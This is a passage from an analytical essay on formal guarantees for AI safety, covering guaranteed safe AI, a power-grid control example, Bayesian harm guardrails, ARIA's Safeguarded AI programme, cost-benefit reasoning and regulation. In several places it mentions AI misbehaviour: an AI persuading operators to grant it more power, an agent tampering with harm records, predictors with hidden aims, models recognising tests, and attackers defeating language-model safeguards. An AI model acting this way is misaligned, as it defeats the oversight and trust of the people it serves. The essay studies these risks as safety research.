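That conclusion assumes the AI can make any change it likes. Developers could instead require a proof with each proposed change and reject the change if the proof fails. They would lose some good changes that nobody managed to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such protections and counts them as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, which seems fair. On that description, though, the theorem implies that provably safe self-improvement will sometimes be slower or more limited than the unrestricted kind, not that safe self-improvement is impossible, and it gives no estimate of the difference.

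Nayebi has a similar pair of results for agents that an attacker may have altered. No program can decide for every such agent whether it will ever break the rules, but a program can check a limited number of steps efficiently.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to an AI's effects on the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their scheme, a powerful AI can run any computation, but it must attach a proof of safety to its work, and a simple checker blocks any work that lacks a valid proof.

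Dalrymple and colleagues generalized the idea the following year as "guaranteed safe AI", which uses the world model, safety specification and verifier described earlier. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their paper also ranks world models. At the lowest level, assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. Higher levels include machine-learned simulators, causal models fully audited by experts, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. A developer could use a stricter model for a robot's motors than for the people around it. For people, the paper suggests listing everything they might do and proving safety for all of it, because predicting human behaviour accurately would itself require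 a very capable AI.

### Running a power grid

Balancing electricity supply and demand is a favourite example because engineers understand it well. Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 Hz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less. The legal limits are 49.5 and 50.5 Hz.

Suppose an AI controls a set of large batteries and can adjust them once a second. Let x be the current deviation from 50 Hz, u the change that the AI makes, and d the change caused by everyone else. A very simplified version has these parts:

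- World model: the next deviation is x + u + d, where d can be anything between −0.04 and 0.04.
- Safety specification: the deviation always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.
- Verifier: a program that proves that, for every x between −0.4 and 0.4, the AI's action removes at least a tenth of the deviation.

If the deviation starts within 0.4, then after one second its size is at most

> 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.4

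The same holds at every later second. The proof works for any pattern of demand that keeps d within its limits, including one that an adversary chooses, so it doesn't depend on predicting what customers will do.

In this example, the size of the deviation serves as a certificate, a quantity whose behaviour shows that the system stays safe. A real grid has thousands of measurements, so nobody could write a suitable certificate by hand. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, suggests training a neural network to act as the certificate. As with proofs about software, checking a certificate is far easier than finding one.

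The guarantee fails if a large power station suddenly shuts down and the disturbance d reaches 0.3. A monitor can compare each measurement with the world model and hand control to a backup that disconnects some customers, much as a Simplex system switches controllers. The engineers could also assume larger disturbances from the start. If they allowed for d up to 0.1, the AI would have to remove a fifth of the deviation each second, and the grid company would have to pay for more batteries.

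Even a small chance of error in the world model compounds over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most e at each step, the real system meets its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a million and each step lasts a second, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and 7.5% for 30 days. The true probability may be much higher, since most modelling errors do no harm. But a guarantee is much easier to believe if it covers a short period, after which the operators check the model again.

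### Objections to the world model and the specification

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing Python programs, likes formal verification but thinks some researchers promise too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that with the three-part design, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

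Other sceptics add that proofs apply to symbols, and that engineers have never proved anything about a physical machine's effects on the world. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot crash. Engineers who use formal methods for spacecraft or driverless cars prove properties of the software, but rely on estimates of how the landing will go or how traffic will behave.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that the world model has to be sound, which is easier than being exact. The grid model describes demand crudely, but any proof based on it holds as long as the real disturbances stay within the range. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where others can criticise them.

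This reply is convincing for the grid, although only measurements can support the limit of 0.04. A monitor helps on the grid because it detects disturbances above the limit in time for the backup to act, but it helps little where the first mistake is already a disaster.

The dispute is sharper in biology, where Tegmark and Omohundro want a verified check on machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds interprets this as requiring a machine to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for people. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that scientists had deliberately simplified.

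Omohundro has replied that they meant something much simpler, a machine that makes only sequences from a list that a group such as a biosafety board has already approved as safe. Such a machine would be far easier to verify, but it could not make anything new until the board approved it, and the safety of the list would depend on the board's judgement. Other supporters suggest a more ambitious checker that would reject any sequence unless it could show that the product cannot enter human cells, which would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Showing this is easier than predicting whether a product will cause illness, but biologists would still have to know every way in which a product could enter a cell or do damage without entering one.

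Specifications raise the same difficulty. Sceptics ask how anyone could express mathematically that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Supporters mostly accept that they can't, and do not offer the approach as a way to build safe chatbots. They propose to specify the acceptable states of a particular system, such as a power grid's frequency range, rather than human values as a whole. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the cases in the last three rows of the table. An AI that kept the grid within its limits while persuading its operators to give it more power would satisfy the specification.

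Hatfield-Dodds also objects that model weights are intractable to reason about, even in a model with only a few billion parameters. This matters less than it seems to, because the design checks the AI's outputs against the world model and doesn't have to examine the large model's weights. In the grid example, the controller could be a small network that a large model designed.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verified software will face competition, expecting machine learning to outperform it at many tasks and people to use machine learning for them. A user can also easily turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answers. Supporters hope that many narrow applications will together cover a lot of valuable work, particularly in defending important infrastructure. Neither side has good figures for how much of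 the economy those applications would include.

The supporters were right, at least about code, that AI could make formal methods much less laborious before dangerous systems arrived. Sceptics had doubted this, but Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that it has already happened. There is no comparable result for world models. An AI can use a proof checker to find out immediately that a proof is wrong, whereas a mistake about the world may stay hidden until something breaks.

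### Bounding the probability of harm

A learned world model could account for the chance that it is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that evaluates an action under many theories of the world and blocks it if the risk is too high. The paper assumes that one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Following the majority could go wrong if the correct theory is in the minority. Always using the theory that predicts the most risk would be safe, but then one absurd theory could block every action.

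The guardrail therefore takes plausibility into account. It gives each theory a starting probability and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrives, so theories that predict the data well gain weight. For a proposed action, it multiplies each theory's current plausibility by the chance of harm that the theory predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data,

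> chance of harm under the true theory ≤ chance of harm under the chosen theory

Suppose an AI wants to take a power line out of service, and three theories of the grid are still possible. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Chance of harm | Plausibility now | Product now | Plausibility later | Product later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 70% | 0.0007 | 90% | 0.0009 |
| B | 2% | 25% | 0.0050 | 9.9% | 0.0020 |
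| C | 90% | 5% | 0.0450 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |

Averaging the theories gives a current risk of about 5%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action if the limit were 10%. The cautious rule uses theory C, under which the risk could be 90%, and blocks the action. Once more data has made C very implausible, the rule uses B, the bound falls to 2%, and the AI may go ahead. The drawbacks are the delay and any safe actions that the guardrail blocks in the meantime.

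The theorem requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, with a starting probability above zero. The simplest version also requires the observations to be independent draws from a fixed source, which won't be true of an agent whose actions change what it sees next. A second version drops this requirement, but its bound holds only with a certain probability and becomes looser as that probability rises.

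Even in the simplest version, the theorem guarantees only that the bound eventually becomes valid, and a developer can't use it to determine whether that has happened yet. In the example, if C is the true theory but misleading data make it look implausible for a while, the guardrail would allow a very dangerous action. Tracking all plausible theories also takes far more computation than is feasible, so a real system would have to approximate.

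This method needs data about when harm occurs, but not a formal definition of harm. The researchers leave the source of that data to future work. They also describe how an agent might tamper with the record by steering towards states where harm occurs but the system records none.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the related worry that the predictor itself might have aims. Its theorem bounds the probability of harm from a predictor with a guardrail. The method trains the predictor so that the consequences of its predictions never affect its training, so it would gain nothing by shading its forecasts to bring about some result. The theorem assumes that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were among the initial candidates. The training method gives a reason to believe this assumption, but the bound depends on it, and people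 worried about hidden aims would want to see something close to it proved.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

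The programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to produce AI that could use them, and applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains.

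Late in 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that ordinary AI companies would probably soon produce the abilities the programme had planned to pay for. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead.

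ARIA then dropped its planned second phase, on applications in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan was based on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Existing projects could run to their planned end. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

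Ammann writes in the revised plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by giving AI agents open-source tools for producing verified software and, later, verified control systems. People would mainly review the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects that include work on certificates for systems that behave partly at random. A real grid controller would need certificates of this kind.

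Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware that people already rely on. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has moved towards the properties that already do well on the four tests. Grid balancing is still on its list of possible demonstrations, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

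## Should safety pay the price?

A developer who can obtain a guarantee still has to decide whether it is worth having. The answer depends on how much harm the guarantee would prevent, compared with what people would give up to get it:

> pay if s × (p − q) × H > C + D

- H is the size of the harm if the system fails. Including deaths means giving them a price, as transport regulators already do.
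- p is the yearly chance of such a failure if the developer relies on testing.
- q is what that chance would be with the guarantee, if the proved property covered every kind of failure. It is above zero because a proof's assumptions can be wrong.
- s is the share of the harm that the property does cover.
- C is the value of the capability lost each year, compared with the tested system.
- D is the value of the safety work that the same people and money would otherwise have done.

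### Two worked examples

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop has a chatbot that answers a million questions a year, and wants to fine-tune it on past customer conversations. It could use differential privacy, or fine-tune without it and then test for leaks. The private version would answer 30,000 fewer questions a year, which staff would have to answer at $5 each. Half of the possible leaks would reveal something from a single conversation, the kind of leak differential privacy covers. If the engineers spent their time on more leak tests instead of differential privacy, they would lower the yearly chance of a leak by half a percentage point.

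The second system is an AI that runs a chemical plant beside a city. Engineers could build a verified interlock, software that blocks any command that would push a tank above its pressure limit. A fifth of the possible disasters would start with a tank exceeding that limit. A verified interlock has to be more cautious than one that has only been tested, so the plant would produce less. The engineers could instead install gas sensors, which would lower the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 20,000.

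| | Chatbot | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm covered (s) | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of failure with testing (p) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of failure with the guarantee (q) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Size of the harm (H) | $2 million | $20 billion |
| **Harm prevented per year** | **$19,000** | **$3.6 million** |
| Capability lost (C) | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Safety work displaced (D) | $10,000 | $1 million |
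| **Total price per year** | **$160,000** | **$2.5 million** |
| Worth paying? | No | Yes |

The guarantee is not worth having for the chatbot because the private version loses too much capability. If it answered only 1,000 fewer questions than the non-private version, the total price would fall to $15,000 and the guarantee would be worth having. With the current loss, a leak would have to do about 17 times as much harm to justify the guarantee. The multiple is that high because a more harmful leak would also make the displaced leak tests more valuable.

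For the plant, the result depends mostly on what share of the possible disasters would start with excess pressure. The interlock is worth its price only if that share is more than about 14%. If it were 5%, the interlock would lower the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.0045 percentage points and the gas sensors would lower it by 0.005, so the sensors would be the better choice. This would be true however many people lived nearby, because a larger harm raises the value of both by the same proportion.

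However high the stakes of advanced AI are, a guarantee has to prevent more harm than other safety work would. Some people argue that the stakes justify almost any loss of capability in exchange for a proof. Very high stakes do make that loss look small, but they also raise the value of all other safety work. Nobody can yet prove that an AI has no hidden aims, so the guarantees available today may cover only a small share of the worst outcomes.

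### Why testing can understate the risk

The main argument for accepting less capability in exchange for formal guarantees is that p is easy to underestimate, because attackers adapt to a defence once they know about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences for language models and found that none held up, though most had looked almost perfect in their original tests.

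Rare failures are also hard to find even when nobody is trying to cause them. By the rule of three, showing that the plant's yearly chance of disaster is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 plant-years without a disaster. If the true chance were 0.2%, the interlock would prevent $7.6 million of harm a year. At 0.05%, it would prevent $1.6 million, which is less than it costs. Engineers can simulate the plant, but simulations can also miss rare cases, as they did with the near-collisions in ACAS Xu.

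A proof also helps people who do not trust the developer. A regulator can run a proof checker without knowing who wrote the proof or why. Someone who relies on a company's test results has to believe that it ran suitable tests and reported any bad results. With advanced AI, they also have to believe that the model did not behave better because it recognised the test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic declines to guarantee that its models will not commit sabotage, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

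Even tests done honestly may not settle an argument about risk. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, and longer studies take so long that stronger models exist before they finish. The company found that this uncertainty weakened its case for industry-wide action.

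A proof would not have helped in that dispute, because nobody can state mathematically what counts as dangerous help. When a proof exists, outsiders still need to see the specification and know that the company is running the program it verified. Both are easier to check than the company's honesty, though the company may refuse to show its code to a rival or a foreign government.

### What else the money could buy

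The first objection concerns D. Developers have limited staff and time, and testing has produced real improvements. Britain's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests in every system it tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that finding them was taking experts longer for some models.

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models, and two withstood every attack it tried. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that the cost of defeating the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among the four. The companies with the weakest safeguards could therefore probably strengthen them a lot by copying what already works at other companies.

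Proofs do not always take resources from other safety work. In *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013), engineers from Airbus and Dassault-Aviation describe using proofs on aircraft software. Airbus found that proving small units of code took less effort overall than testing them, partly because the proofs made later maintenance easier.

At Dassault, an expert needed about a month to set up an automated analysis of how flight-control software handles abnormal inputs. Checking this by hand also took about a month, so the analysis saved no time on the first release. It saved about a month of work on each later release because engineers could rerun it.

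An AI developer can expect similar savings from proofs about software that changes little between models, such as a permission check. A proof about the model itself is less worthwhile because it may no longer hold after retraining.

### False confidence

A narrow certificate can make people careless about the risks it doesn't cover. In the plant, four-fifths of the original 0.1% risk, or 0.08%, has nothing to do with tank pressure. The interlock lowers the total risk by 0.018 percentage points. If the operators see the word "verified" and relax, so that the uncovered risk rises by more than 22.5%, the plant becomes more dangerous than it was without the proof.

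Moy and colleagues note that the errors in aircraft software already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code, and that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The software seems to have done what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

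This objection is weaker if the certificate states its limits and someone remains responsible for the other risks. It also applies to test scores, which people can misread just as easily, although a score of 94% at least shows that failures are possible, which "proved safe" does not.

### Losing users to a less safe rival

The third objection is that a safer but weaker system may lose its users. If half of them leave for a more capable rival with no guarantee, the guarantee protects only the half who stayed. The rival also earns more money to spend on its next model.

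Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

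The argument is plausible, but it also suits any company that does not want to stop. It assumes that rivals would not slow down in response and that the careful company's research does more good than its models do harm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider such promises from AI companies worthless. A company could abandon a voluntary guarantee in the same way.

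### Guaranteeing only some parts

One reply to these objections is to guarantee only the parts of a system that need it. The shop could skip private training and instead verify a permission check that lets the chatbot open only the logged-in customer's records. Suppose 40% of the possible leaks involve the chatbot opening someone else's file. Using the same invented chances as before, the check would prevent $15,200 of harm a year. If it lost $2,000 of capability and displaced $5,000 of other safety work, its benefit would be more than twice its $7,000 cost.

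*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proved boundary that controls who can authorise an action, and a tested defence meant to stop untrusted text from influencing the model's answers. Attackers who adapted to the system sometimes got past the tested defence and changed an answer, for example into a haiku. All 12 of their attempts to authorise an action failed. Twelve failures would be weak evidence alone, but the researchers had also checked the boundary exhaustively.

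This approach keeps the loss of capability small, but the developer still needs tests for everything the proof leaves out.

### Requiring guarantees of everyone

If every developer has to provide the same guarantee, none loses users to a rival that skipped it, at least where the law applies. But a requirement doesn't make the guarantee better value. If every shop had to train its chatbot privately, each would still lose $160,000 to prevent $19,000 of harm.

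Requiring a formal guarantee makes most sense when its benefit to everyone outweighs the lost capability, but the developer would not accept that loss voluntarily. The guarantee also has to be achievable, which for now rules out requiring proof that a language model is honest.

### Waiting for cheaper proofs

Developers can do worse by waiting to verify a system, even though AI is making proofs much less laborious. Suppose verifying the interlock is a one-off job that will take only a tenth as much of the engineers' time next year because of AI. Waiting would save $0.9 million of other safety work, but the plant would go without protection worth $2.1 million after subtracting the lost production, so the owner should not wait.

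The shop would gain little from easier proofs, because nearly all of what it gives up for the guarantee is capability. That loss would shrink only if someone found a better method of private training. Waiting is most sensible when the proof takes a lot of labour and the system cannot do much harm in the meantime.

### Who can make developers pay

Courts could make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough.

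One reason is that a disaster can't cost the plant's owner more than the owner is worth. If the owner is worth $1 billion and a disaster would do $20 billion of damage, the interlock prevents only $180,000 of the owner's expected losses a year and costs $1.5 million in production. The owner would refuse it even though the city would be better off with it. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but only up to the amount insured.

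Regulators can act before anything goes wrong. Civil aviation is the best precedent, because its rules specify when a proof can count as evidence. Suppliers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178, which requires more evidence the worse a failure would be. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work, according to Moy and colleagues.

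The 1992 version of the aviation software standard DO-178 allowed companies to use proofs, but *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) points out that the company alone had to convince the authorities to accept them. Airbus did so for some of its software. In late 2011, a supplement called DO-333 set out when a proof can replace a test. NASA explains that companies can now get credit for proofs without justifying them as an alternative method.

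DO-333 also deals with some of the ways in which a proof can mislead. When engineers test software, they measure which lines of code the tests have run, and this can reveal missing requirements or code that nobody asked for. A proof gives no such measurement, so the supplement requires other checks in its place:

- Engineers must justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.
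- They must show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- They must show that no output depends on data it should not use.
- They must look for code that serves no requirement, by review or some other method that is not a proof.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-333 but does not require it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) describes the standard and its supplements as one acceptable way to meet the regulations, though a company that chooses it must follow it fully. The FAA demands strong evidence, and companies use proofs where they are cheaper or better than tests.

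Proofs did not become routine as soon as they were officially accepted. NASA expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 gives, so it paid for worked examples. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to a typical flight guidance system to show companies and regulators what acceptable evidence might look like.

Aviation's record also supports testing. Moy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, since the 1992 standard appeared, nobody had died as a result of aircraft software failing to implement its requirements. Most of that software was tested rather than proved correct. However, the tests checked code against detailed written requirements, which a language model does not have. An AI regulator could copy the aviation rules most easily for permission checks, shutdown switches and the software that protects a model's parameters from theft.

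Current AI laws do much less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois laws on the most capable models focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws give developers little reason to pay for a proof. Aviation suggests that this would change if a regulator could block a release for lack of evidence, because developers would then save money by using a proof wherever it was the cheaper way to provide that evidence.

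### What AI companies say they would give up

The 2026 debate about slowing AI development gives some idea of how much capability the leading companies would sacrifice for safety. It concerns delays and limits, which, like proofs, make a company's models weaker than they would otherwise be.

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will also delay if needed to match them. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

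In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). White reports that other major developers supported the call (*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In November, Amodei proposed laws that would include mandatory testing and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Amodei still rejected a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

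The second essay also described delays that Anthropic had accepted voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

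Critics thought the offer was far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tried to estimate what each step would achieve:

| Step | Estimated delay to fully automated AI research |
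|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied to every new model | About 2 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. This is a middle estimate from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with the extra time. Still, it suggests that a company can make what it considers a large sacrifice and delay the danger very little.

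Judging by these offers, no leading company is likely to accept the largest losses of capability voluntarily. Google puts differentially private training about five years behind ordinary training, and Amodei considers six weeks a lot. Asking for proofs about the software around the model is more realistic, especially now that AI can write many of them in weeks. A company that delays training to protect its model's parameters could use some of that time to verify the software that guards them.
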